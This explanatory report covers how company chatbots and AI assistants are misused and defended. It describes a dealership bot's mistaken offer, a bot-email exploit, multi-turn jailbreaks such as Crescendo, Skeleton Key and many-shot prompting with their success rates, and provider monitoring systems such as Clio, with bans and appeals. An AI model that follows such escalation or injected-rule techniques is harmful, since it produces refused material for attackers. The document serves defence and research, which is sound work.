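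In 2026, Zack Giacomelli texted a BMW dealership in Toronto to ask whether it would buy back his 2021 X3. The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* reports that the dealership's chatbot, "Quinn", offered $27,162.79. When Giacomelli countered with $28,000, Quinn said that sounded reasonable and suggested an appointment that afternoon. A sales consultant then called to withdraw the offer and told him that Quinn was a chatbot.

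The original offer was exactly what Giacomelli still owed on the car. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), the dealership said the bot had confused his loan balance with the purchase price. The dealership reinstated the offer after CBC News contacted it. Giacomelli had bargained with the bot, as people do when they sell a car, but he hadn't tricked it, so a filter that looked only for jailbreaks would not have detected anything.

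### How company bots differ from general assistants

Often only the system prompt restricts a company's chatbot to its task. Fullpath described its product as a limited version of ChatGPT for car shoppers, yet White got it to write a computer program by asking directly. The underlying model could still write code, play characters and follow rules a customer made up, because it had learned to do all of that long before a dealer deployed it.

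The company using the bot may also know very little about it. OpenAI supplied the model behind the Chevrolet bot, Fullpath built the product, and the dealership put it on its website. When Business Insider called the dealership, a salesperson had heard of some strange activity but couldn't say much more. Fullpath estimated that several hundred dealers used its chatbots, so a trick that worked on one site might work on others. VentureBeat reported similar incidents at other dealerships.

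Unlike a large provider, a small company may not monitor its conversations at all. Fullpath's first warning was the volume of traffic, which one customer patiently negotiating a discount wouldn't have noticeably increased. Some providers let a business attach an identifier to each customer's messages, which makes repeated misuse easier to trace.

A company bot can sometimes do things that a general assistant cannot, such as look up an order or issue a refund. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes the work of Inti De Ceukelaire, a security researcher who earned more than $50,000 in rewards from companies by testing their customer-service chatbots over a few weekends. Some of the bots could email a transcript of the chat to the customer. De Ceukelaire forged the sender's address on an email so that a bot would treat him as a genuine customer.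 He combined this with an instruction in the chat, and the bot emailed text that would have been harmless in the chat window to someone else, as a fraudulent message from the company's own address.

### What reduces the harm

A rule in software outside the model is the most dependable protection for refunds, as it is for the shoe shop's discount codes. The bot could send that software the customer's order number, then tell the customer whether the refund was approved. A customer might still persuade the bot to request 40% off, but the software would reject the request.

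However, the bot could still tell the customer that they had a 40% discount, and after the Air Canada ruling a company can't assume that such a statement has no legal weight. A second check can compare any price or promise in a draft reply with the shop's records, and replace the reply if they don't match. This would also have helped in Toronto, where a valuation from the dealer's system would have revealed the mix-up with the loan. Air Canada's link to the right policy was a weaker safeguard, since it left the customer to notice the contradiction.

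Heaton advises a separate check for each action a bot can take. For example, a transcript feature could send transcripts only to the address on the customer's account, and only after the customer has logged in. Looking up an order needs a different check, because the danger there is that a stranger sees someone else's details.

Topic limits can keep a sales bot from writing software, and they work better when a separate classifier enforces them than when they are only written in the system prompt. They would have stopped White's request but probably not Bakke's, because he was asking a car dealer's bot about buying a car. DPD's bot was also on topic, since it was talking about DPD. A company therefore also has to restrict what the bot may say about permitted topics, for instance by having it answer policy questions only with approved text.

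A short turn limit suits a customer-service bot better than it suited Bing, because most customers have a single question. The company could pass the conversation to staff after several turns, or as soon as a customer asks for an exception. An employee with access to the customer's account can check claims that the bot cannot verify.

Some governments are starting to regulate this handover, mainly to help customers who can't get past a bot. From 1 January 2027, California businesses must try to connect these customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses customer-service rules that New York City proposed in October. A company that has staff on hand for this could also have them approve unusual offers. In Toronto, an employee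 caught the mistake only after the bot had named a price and suggested a time to close the deal.

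## 2024: researchers document escalation across a conversation

In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic and at Microsoft each described an attack that uses the text in a model's context to overcome its refusal training. The Anthropic attack puts hundreds of fake exchanges into one very long prompt. The Microsoft attack, called Crescendo, escalates over the turns of an ordinary conversation.

### How Crescendo works

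The user begins with a harmless question, often historical, about a subject close to the goal. The user then picks something from the assistant's answer and asks for slightly more, such as detail on one item or a stronger version of the same material. After a few of these steps, the assistant produces something it would have refused at the start. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) explain in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* that the user barely has to mention the goal. The assistant's replies supply the sensitive words, and the user can refer to them as "it" or "the second one".

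If the assistant refuses, the user can go back and reword the last message. ChatGPT and Gemini let people edit sent messages, which also removed the refusal from the context. Where an app had no edit button, the researchers started a new chat. Rewording helped more with some goals than with others. Without rewording, an automated version of the attack got GPT-4 to write one piece of political misinformation on every run but had trouble getting it to write an extremist manifesto.

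A Crescendo conversation is harder to share than a prompt like DAN. When the researchers replayed successful conversations on a different model, most tasks still worked, but less often than with a conversation made for that model. The later questions referred to replies the second model had never given. Anyone can learn the general approach, though, and it takes no technical skill.

In June 2024, Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* described another attack over several turns. The user asks the model to add a rule to its guidelines so that it attaches a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing. The attack worked on seven models from six companies, and once a model had accepted the rule, the user could ask for forbidden material directly.

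### Results on the models of early 2024

Russinovich and his colleagues first tried Crescendo by hand on seven systems: ChatGPT with GPT-4, two versions each of Gemini and Claude, and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They chose ten tasks, ranging from profanity and misinformation to instructions for weapons and drugs, and made up to four attempts at each. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and system. In two of the 69, Gemini wrote the material but its output triggered a filter.

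They then built Crescendomation, a program that used GPT-4 as the attacker. GPT-4 wrote each new message based on the target's replies, for up to ten turns. The table compares Crescendomation with PAIR, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt, and with Anthropic's many-shot attack. The comparison used 50 standard test requests, with ten attempts at each.

| Attack | GPT-4, average attempt | GPT-4, at least one success in ten | Gemini Pro, average attempt | Gemini Pro, at least one success in ten |
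|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |

The many-shot figures may be too low. Anthropic had not released its code, so the researchers wrote their own version, took the examples from another dataset and used 100 of them instead of the 128 Anthropic suggested.

The gap between the columns shows how much retries help. Almost half of the individual attempts on GPT-4 failed, but 49 of the 50 requests succeeded within ten attempts. Researchers later disputed how much of the success of such attacks comes from the conversation rather than the retries.

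Crescendo usually needed few turns. On a separate set of 15 tasks, the shortest successful conversation averaged 2.8 turns for GPT-4 and 3.3 for Claude 3 Opus, though one task took ten turns with Claude. In 13 of the 75 combinations of model and task, a single turn was enough, so those successes involved no escalation. Most of these were tasks involving political or medical misinformation, which the models of the time often wrote with little persuasion.

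GPT-4 also acted as the judge. It sometimes marked a reply as a failure for breaking safety rules, even after recognizing that the reply had completed the task. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 check the first verdict and reverse it where the reasoning made no sense. They read only the highest-scoring replies themselves, so the success rates depend largely on GPT-4's judgement. The providers have since replaced all of these models.

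### A discount in five steps

Suppose the shoe shop's bot keeps to its 10% discount limit when a customer asks directly for 40% off, so the customer tries again in five steps. The shop's classifier scores text from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. The invented scores in the table show the difference between checking each message and checking the whole conversation.

| Step | What the customer asks for | Score of the message alone | Score of the conversation so far |
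|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasons why shops give discounts | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | An example of a customer who might deserve more than 10% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 3 | A sample email apologising to that customer and offering money off | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 4 | The same email with the figure changed to 40% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 5 | The email again, with the real customer's name and order number in it | 0.02 | 0.90 |

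The per-message check passes all five messages. The last one scores lower than most of the others because people routinely give customer-service bots their order numbers. Combined with the earlier text, it completes a written offer of 40% off, addressed to a real customer. The whole-conversation check stops the exchange at step 4, before the customer receives an offer in their name.

A check on the bot's replies could also catch this without the conversation history, if it included the 10% limit. The final email contains both the forbidden figure and the order number, even though no single customer message does. This works less well when the harmful result is split across several replies.

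Checking the whole conversation has drawbacks. A shop employee drafting a template for complaints might take the same first four steps, and the classifier would block them too. The classifier also has to process more text. With 50-word messages and 200-word replies, rechecking the conversation each time the customer writes means processing 2,750 words over five turns, compared with 250 for checking each message alone.

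### Many-shot jailbreaking

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes a single prompt containing a long series of fake exchanges, in which a user asks harmful questions and an assistant answers them, followed by the question the attacker wants answered. Anil, Durmus and colleagues found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that five fake exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

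Users of the ChatGPT and Claude apps could not insert fake turns, so the standard version of the attack required an API, the connection through which software sends text to a model. The prompt is full of openly harmful material, so it is much easier to filter than a Crescendo conversation. The attack is relevant here mainly because it lets researchers measure how far context can outweigh training.

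The researchers found that the effect of adding examples follows a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n\text{ examples})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side is the average negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful reply. It falls as that reply becomes more likely and would reach zero if the reply were certain. On the right, $n$ is the number of examples, $C$ sets how unlikely the reply is to begin with, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the examples take effect, and $K$ is the lower limit on the left side, however many examples are added.

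For a single request with $C = 10$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, the left side is 10 with one example, which means a probability of about 1 in 22,000. With 16 examples the left side falls to 2.5, a probability of 8%, and with 256 it falls to 0.625, a probability of 54%.

Ordinary refusal training made harmful replies less likely when there were few examples, but it didn't slow the effect of adding more. In the formula, it raised $C$ and left $\alpha$ about the same. If training doubles $C$ to 20 in the example above, an attacker needs 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach 54%. That is a good defence if the model can read only 500 examples, but it fails if the provider expands the context window (the maximum amount of text the model can read at once) enough to fit all 1,024. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), context windows had grown from about 4,000 tokens at the start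 of 2023 to 1,000,000 or more in some models.

The formula comes from tests with up to a few hundred examples, so applying it to thousands is an extrapolation. A high enough $K$ would also keep harmful replies rare no matter how long the prompt was, but none of the training that Anil and colleagues tried raised it noticeably. They also trained a model on the attack, using prompts with up to ten fake exchanges, and then tested it with up to 30. $C$ rose again and $\alpha$ barely changed.

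This weakness may be difficult to remove without making the model less useful. Power laws of the same form described how models improved at harmless tasks, such as trivia questions, as the prompt included more examples. People rely on this ability, called in-context learning, whenever they show a model a few samples of what they want. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from examples and so tended to need fewer before giving a harmful reply.

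Changing the prompt worked better as a defense than training. In one test, adding warnings before and after a prompt with 205 fake exchanges cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Putting examples of refusals at the start cut it only to 54%. The researchers did not measure whether the warnings made the model worse at ordinary work.

Later work supports the basic finding. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same power law in a small Llama 3.1 model. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) finds that as harmful examples accumulate, the model's internal representation of the final question moves away from the region associated with refusal, much as if someone had retrained the model. Its proposed defence counters this shift by adding one fixed example of safe behaviour to the end of the prompt.

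### Human attackers against published defences

In August 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, reported a study in which experienced people tried to get past four defences by chatting with a model. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested defences that other researchers had developed, all applied to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The attackers tried to obtain 240 harmful outputs from the HarmBench test set. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three people could try it, each starting from scratch. An attempt counted as a success only if a second person and GPT-4o agreed.

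Human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences whose developers had reported single-digit success rates for automated single-message attacks. The gap was clearest for Cygnet, a commercial defence whose developers had reported 0% for every automated attack they tried. People succeeded against it 70.4% of the time. Against the other three defences, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average.

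The researchers collected 537 successful jailbreak conversations containing 2,912 user messages, or about five and a half messages each. About 92% of the successes on HarmBench needed more than one turn. The attackers assigned each success to one of seven main tactics. Only one of these tactics was gradual escalation, in which harmless-looking steps add up to a harmful request. Others included disguising the request with symbols and presenting it as fiction.

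The study does not show how much the extra turns helped, because nobody tested the same people limited to one message. People could also adapt to each reply, adjust the randomness of the model's answers, and send as many messages as they could type in half an hour. The researchers warn against directly comparing the results with those of the automated attacks. They tested the models without separate classifiers, so the 70% figure is not an estimate for a full assistant such as ChatGPT.

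Even so, the results undermined the common practice of judging defences by automated attacks. Cygnet did better than one of its rivals against automated attacks but worse against people, so a developer choosing between the two on automated scores would have picked the one that people found easier to break. Anyone who claims that a defence protects a chat product now needs to test it against attackers who can respond to the model's replies.

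Scale AI published most of the conversations for others to use in such tests, after removing the models' answers and some sensitive material. But the prompts in a recorded conversation stay the same even when a new model answers differently. Russinovich and colleagues had run into this problem with Crescendo and proposed using Crescendomation to generate new conversations for each model. This is also far cheaper than hiring people, although a program may not try everything a person would.

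### Why gradual escalation works

A language model continues the text it is given, so once a conversation has moved toward a subject, the model is likely to continue in that direction. Russinovich and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, whose output probabilities anyone can inspect. As they added increasingly angry sentences after a friendly one, a swear word became steadily more likely to come next. In another test, they put one of the model's earlier replies back into the context a sentence at a time. The chance that the model would comply with the next request generally rose with each sentence, except when a sentence acknowledged that the subject was controversial. Removing the most influential sentence made little difference in the end, which suggests the effect builds up across the whole text.

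A related explanation is that the model treats its own earlier replies as already accepted. The researchers tried three requests in sequence: a history of swearing in English, a history of one particular swear word, and a paragraph using "it". They estimated how often the model would comply from the probability that its reply would start with "Sure".

| Requests in the conversation | Estimated compliance with the last one |
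|---|---|
| History of the word | 36.2% |
| History of swearing, then history of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word, then a paragraph using "it" | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, but the last request names the word | Under 1% |

The last two rows are requests for the same paragraph. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Crescendo*, compare the effect to the "foot in the door" technique from psychology, in which people who agree to a small favour become more likely to agree to a larger one. The comparison describes the pattern but doesn't explain it. The model may simply have learned to refuse messages that contain the swear word, whoever brought the subject up. The result also comes from only one model and one mild request.

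Many-shot jailbreaking suggests that the model doesn't need to have written the earlier replies, since fake ones also work. Anil and colleagues found that swapping the "user" and "assistant" labels did not weaken the attack. The text may only need to be in the context, and Crescendo lets someone without API access put it there.

Another explanation is that models get little training in refusing late in a conversation. Li, Han and colleagues note that developers often do refusal training on single-turn conversations, so the training data contains many examples of refusing an opening request but few of refusing a sixth request after five helpful answers. This is plausible and fits the failure of the four defences against human attackers. But it does not seem to be the whole explanation, because adding longer attacks to the training data only delayed the problem in Anthropic's many-shot tests.

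The attacker also spreads the intent across several messages. In *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails*, Microsoft said that its standard filter could not detect Crescendo because no individual prompt was a threat on its own. When the company gave the same, unchanged detectors the earlier conversation as well, the attack became significantly less effective. This is good evidence that the filter lacked context, but it explains less about why the model complies, since the model receives the whole conversation on every turn. Microsoft's explanation is that each request asks for only a small addition to what the model has just written.

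Attacks over long conversations could also succeed through persistence alone. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks over several turns, compared three ways of making the same harmful requests: asking once, asking repeatedly with small changes in wording, and working up to the request from safe topics.

| Model | Asking once | Asking repeatedly | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
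| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition made the conversation about as long but helped very little. In a second experiment, on seven models, the researchers kept the number of turns the same and changed the order of the questions leading up to the request. On Llama 3, questions that became steadily more harmful led to success 82% of the time, compared with 48% for a random order and 46% for questions that stayed mild. On three of the seven models, one of the other arrangements worked just as well as gradual escalation. Escalation therefore has an effect beyond lengthening the conversation, but the size of that effect depends on the model.

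### Microsoft's first countermeasures

The Crescendo researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing it, and one company worked with them to improve its filters. Microsoft updated the software behind its own assistants, including Copilot. Before then, Microsoft had defended against malicious prompts with the system prompt and a filter on each input.

Microsoft's main addition was a filter that reads the pattern of the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. The company could introduce it quickly because its existing detectors already worked better with more text. It gave no attack success rates from before and after the filter's introduction, and no false positive rate, so outsiders could not tell how much protection the filter added or how many harmless conversations it interrupted.

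Microsoft also described an "AI Watchdog", a separate model trained on examples of attacks that checks both the user's prompts and the assistant's replies. The company said that malicious instructions would not influence the watchdog because it was a separate system. It has an advantage over the main model because it takes no part in the conversation and has nothing to continue. But it still has to read the attacker's text, so an attacker could look for wording that misleads both models.

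Russinovich and colleagues tested two simpler defences that wrap every user message in a reminder to behave ethically or put safety first. Both made some of the most difficult tasks harder for the attacker but had little effect on others, such as political misinformation. Giving Crescendomation more turns and more chances to reword a refused message partly offset the defences' effect.

In July 2025, Russinovich and Salem wrote that they knew of no defences against jailbreaks over several turns other than output filters. This seems to conflict with what Microsoft had said about its conversation filter 15 months earlier. They may have meant only defences that other researchers had published and tested, or they may have thought the filter was too easy to get around. Providers have since developed classifiers to read whole conversations.

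### How researchers now classify these attacks

By August 2026, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues had found 45 methods for jailbreaking a model over several turns or conversations. They sort the methods by how the attacker arranges the harmful intent, because this determines how much a defender has to read to notice it. Many-shot jailbreaking is not among the 45 because it uses a fake conversation inside a single prompt.

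| Type of attack | What it would look like at the shoe shop | What a defender usually has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | The customer moves from general questions to a 40% offer | The whole conversation |
| Strategy refinement | The customer notes which arguments fail and changes approach | The whole conversation |
| Trajectory branching | The customer tries several versions of the conversation and continues the most promising | All the related versions together |
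| Session splitting | The customer gets parts of the offer from separate chats and puts them together | All the separate chats together |

A method can belong to more than one type. Crescendo counts as dialogue escalation because it escalates in small steps, and as strategy refinement because the attacker chooses each step after reading the last reply. The Scale AI attackers' methods fall under the first three types.

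The researchers ran experiments only on dialogue escalation and strategy refinement, because they found no suitable software for testing the components of branching and splitting separately. Their conclusions about what a defender needs against those two attacks come from analysing how the attacks work, though the logic is fairly simple. If each chat contains one harmless piece and the user assembles the pieces elsewhere, no single chat contains the harmful result.

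A defender can assess the whole conversation so far without waiting for it to end. The researchers suggest updating a risk score after each turn and looking more closely once the score passes a threshold, as the shoe shop's classifier did at step 4. The same approach can work across separate chats if the provider can tell that they belong to one person, which is easy when the person uses one account but much harder when they use several.

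## 2024 to 2026: how providers monitor accounts and traffic

A marketer who wants 300 fake reviews of a shoe shop could open 20 accounts with a public assistant and use 15 chats per account, asking for one cheerful review in each. Every chat would look like a satisfied customer asking for help with the wording, so checking whole conversations would reveal no more than checking single messages. The provider could detect the marketer only from the number of similar requests, so it would have to compare chats both within and across accounts.

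No team could read millions of chats a day, and many chats contain private matters that staff have no reason to see. Anthropic has described two systems in which a language model does most of the reading. Clio looks for patterns across many users, while hierarchical summarisation examines one user at a time in detail.

### Clio

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how the system turns a large sample of chats into a browsable map of topics:

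1. A small model reads each chat and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private information.
2. Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm then sorts the chats into clusters by how close their numbers are.
3. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
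4. The model arranges the clusters, which can run to thousands, under a few dozen broad headings, so that an analyst can start at the top and work down.

The marketer's 300 chats would all produce an answer like "write a positive review of a shoe shop", so they would probably land in the same cluster even if the marketer had worded every request differently. Software that searches for repeated phrases would miss those reworded requests. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio costs $48.81 per 100,000 chats, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

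When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the software drops any cluster with too few chats or accounts. A model then reads the cluster summaries and removes clusters that still contain private information, including anything that would identify a small group, such as a 15-person business.

To test how well Clio sorts chats by subject, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on known subjects. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attributed part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which probably also made the test chats worse. Staff compared 200 real chats with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long chats on several subjects, where the summary left out some requests.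 In an audit of 5,000 chats, none of the final clusters contained private data.

These results measure how well Clio describes and sorts chats, but not what share of the misuse on Claude it finds, because nobody has a complete list of that misuse to compare it with.

### What Clio found

For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a cluster back to the accounts in it. Tamkin and colleagues report a case in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the chats broke the rules, but investigators concluded that somebody was running the accounts together to produce spam, and removed the accounts.

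Another cluster came from accounts that all used the same complicated prompt to start sexual role-play. A provider would see much the same pattern if many accounts used a jailbreak copied from a forum. Anthropic also used Clio to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its classifiers. Claude rated chats from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of chats the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly matched (a correlation of 0.71). Where they differed, the classifiers often flagged people asking for help with a CV, programmers with security questions, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster does. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the chats in a cluster of role-play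 without limits on sensitive themes.

Clio needs many similar chats to show a pattern, so it may miss a single extreme case. It also cannot establish what a user intends. For these reasons, Anthropic doesn't automatically ban anyone based on a cluster.

### Hierarchical summarisation

Anthropic developed hierarchical summarisation for the tool, launched in October 2024, that lets Claude operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking interest in their adverts. A classifier that scores one click at a time can't tell these apart. Adding up its scores doesn't help much, because a thousand low scores could also come from a thousand harmless clicks.

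*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a two-stage process. First, a model summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, recording what the user wanted and any real-world effects. Then a model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report rates the possible harm and cites the interactions that support the rating.

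The first stage is necessary because a model can read only so much at once. A hundred interactions of 10,000 tokens each come to a million tokens, while a hundred summaries of 300 tokens each come to 30,000.

A human reviewer reads the report first. If it looks worrying, they open the interactions it cites and a random sample of the others. The sample is a useful precaution because a model that has misread the pattern would tend to cite interactions that fit its mistake.

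Anthropic's staff compared the first-stage summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. At that accuracy rate, about 12 summaries in 300 would be misleading, which would rarely hide a pattern that runs through all 300. Sumers and colleagues call the second-stage reports, which a reviewer sees first, highly reliable but give no figure.

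The model can also flag concerns that its instructions don't specifically cover, as it did with attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Apart from the activity of known testers, however, the worst behaviour the system had found by then was a limited amount of advertising spam.

In the fake-review example, a report on one account would describe 15 reviews of the same shop, which is odd but not strong evidence of abuse. Clio could connect the 20 accounts, and a reviewer could then ask for a report on each.

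### From a flag to a ban

In April 2026, OpenAI said it first flags chats automatically, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Trained reviewers then read the flagged chats in context. If they ban someone, the ban can also cover that person's other accounts, and the person can appeal.

OpenAI can warn users for trying to get around its safety filters, even if they fail. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists such attempts among the common reasons for a warning, and further violations can lead to restrictions or a permanent ban.

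In November 2026 OpenAI added a step between a warning and a ban for people who look for child sexual abuse material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT interrupts the attempt, removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, but still offers specialist support. Repeated attempts can lead to longer pauses, a closed account or a report to the authorities.

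### Why most first flags are wrong

Providers need these intermediate steps because most of a classifier's flags are wrong when abuse is rare, as in the earlier example of ChatGPT's traffic. Checking the flagged chats a second time can make most of the remaining flags correct. Suppose an assistant handles a billion chats a day and 1 in 10,000 is abusive. A classifier catches 95% of the abusive chats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The second check keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the wrong ones.

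| | Abusive chats | Harmless chats | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chats | 100,000 | 999,900,000 | – |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95,000 | 999,900 | 9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 85,500 | 9,999 | 90% |

Each check multiplies the odds that a flagged chat is abusive. The multiplier is the share of abusive chats that the check flags, divided by the share of harmless ones:

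$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times \frac{0.95}{0.001} \times \frac{0.90}{0.01} \approx 8.6$$

There are therefore about 8.6 correct flags for every wrong one, which is 90%.

The calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, meaning the second check is no more likely to flag a harmless chat that the classifier flagged than any other harmless chat. In practice, both may well make the same mistakes. If both mistake Dungeons & Dragons for real violence, the second check will keep far more than 1% of the classifier's false flags. If it kept 20%, about 200,000 harmless chats would remain flagged, and only 30% of the flags would be correct.

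The second check also discards 9,500 correct flags, so the system misses 14,500 abusive chats a day instead of 5,000. But it makes human review more manageable. At five minutes per flag, reviewing everything the classifier flags would take more than 11,000 people working eight-hour days. Reviewing only the flags that remain after the second check would take about 1,000.

Providers seldom publish how often their flags are correct, but some figures are available for OpenAI's new image classifier for child abuse material. OpenAI estimates that it flags 48% fewer images than the old one while finding about as many abusive ones, which makes each flag about twice as likely to be correct. Newsroom America reports that at fal, an early user, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, and that at invideo AI, another early user, one flagged case in four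 led to a ban. Neither company's figure necessarily applies to text, where a harmful request and a novelist's question can look the same.

### When the user is another company's customer

A provider can't ban one of the shoe shop's customers if it can't tell them apart in the shop's traffic. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore let a business attach an identifier to each request. The business creates the identifier by hashing the customer's email address or account number, which scrambles it into a code. The same customer always gets the same code, so the provider can recognize the customer without receiving the address or account number.

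OpenAI says it uses these identifiers to block one person instead of a whole organisation. It may first delay the reply while it runs extra checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier, which it currently has no way to undo. A business whose traffic repeatedly scores as high-risk gets a warning email and can lose access to the model, usually after seven days. So if the shoe shop had sent no identifiers and one customer kept asking its bot about dangerous biology, every customer could lose the bot.

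Identifiers are optional at both companies, and they work only if the shop stops blocked customers from signing up again. Anthropic recommends that businesses require users to have an account, and that they warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders themselves. The shop would have to act against discount fraud itself anyway, because OpenAI's identifier blocks currently apply to suspicious biology and chemistry requests, not to attempts to get a discount.

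### Bans and appeals

Anthropic has published ban figures for four consecutive half-years. The earliest are in *Platform Security* (2025) and the latest are in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
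| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and the company gives no reason. More users, more automated accounts or stricter detection could all have contributed. The totals also include people banned for using Claude from an unsupported country, so they don't measure jailbreaking or even misuse.

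Reversals rose faster still, and more than one appeal in ten now succeeds. Anthropic may be making more mistakes, or it may be reviewing appeals more generously. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would be mistakes. The true number is probably much lower, because innocent users have much more reason to appeal than a spammer with a thousand accounts. But some innocent users give up, so the 42,000 reversals probably undercount the mistakes.

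For the same half-year, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports by the company to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child abuse material. Anthropic made 15,079. OpenAI also received 146 government requests for the content of users' chats and 28 emergency requests.

No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts, complains that an ordinary user's only recourse is "a form and silence". It wants every appeal to get a real review and a real reason. A banned person may lose a tool they pay for and depend on at work. If they don't know which chat caused the ban, they can't explain that chat, and their appeal is likely to fail even if they did nothing wrong, so a low reversal rate is poor evidence that the bans were right. The campaign also notes that a public post sometimes gets a company to look again, but this does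 little for people without an audience.

Anthropic replies that its Safeguards team can investigate any ban a user appeals, and that banned users can still log in to export their data. OpenAI says it reviews appeals to confirm the outcome. In these replies, neither company says how often it upholds a mistaken ban. An outside auditor could find out by rechecking a random sample of upheld bans, including the chats that led to them.

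### What monitoring catches, and when

Providers also publish threat reports on groups they have caught. The most elaborate case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) is a business that sold political influence to clients in several countries. It ran more than 100 fake social media accounts and used Claude to decide when each one should like, share or comment on a post. Anthropic's investigators used Clio and hierarchical summarisation to investigate the report's cases. They banned the operator, but by then the fake accounts had interacted with tens of thousands of real ones.

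Anthropic seems to have caught some of the others earlier. It could not confirm that a recruitment scam had any victims, or that a beginner who used Claude to write malware had deployed it. Harm may still have occurred, because Anthropic sees only what happens in its own chats.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the model refused to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The user also asked it to edit status reports about a wider set of covert operations. The contents of those reports led OpenAI to conclude that the effort was large and sustained. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also banned accounts behind romance scams and fake law firms.

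An investigation can also start with little evidence. The one described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with some AI-generated social media posts, which led investigators to a supposed Israeli think tank that was run from Russia and had a website full of copied academic work. It appears to have reached few people.

By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks in about 20 months, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). These cases don't show how much monitoring misses, because the companies choose which cases to publish and can't report on groups that nobody detected.

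### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it, but found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. The Logic, relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the messages referred to gun violence and that employees had discussed alerting Canadian police.

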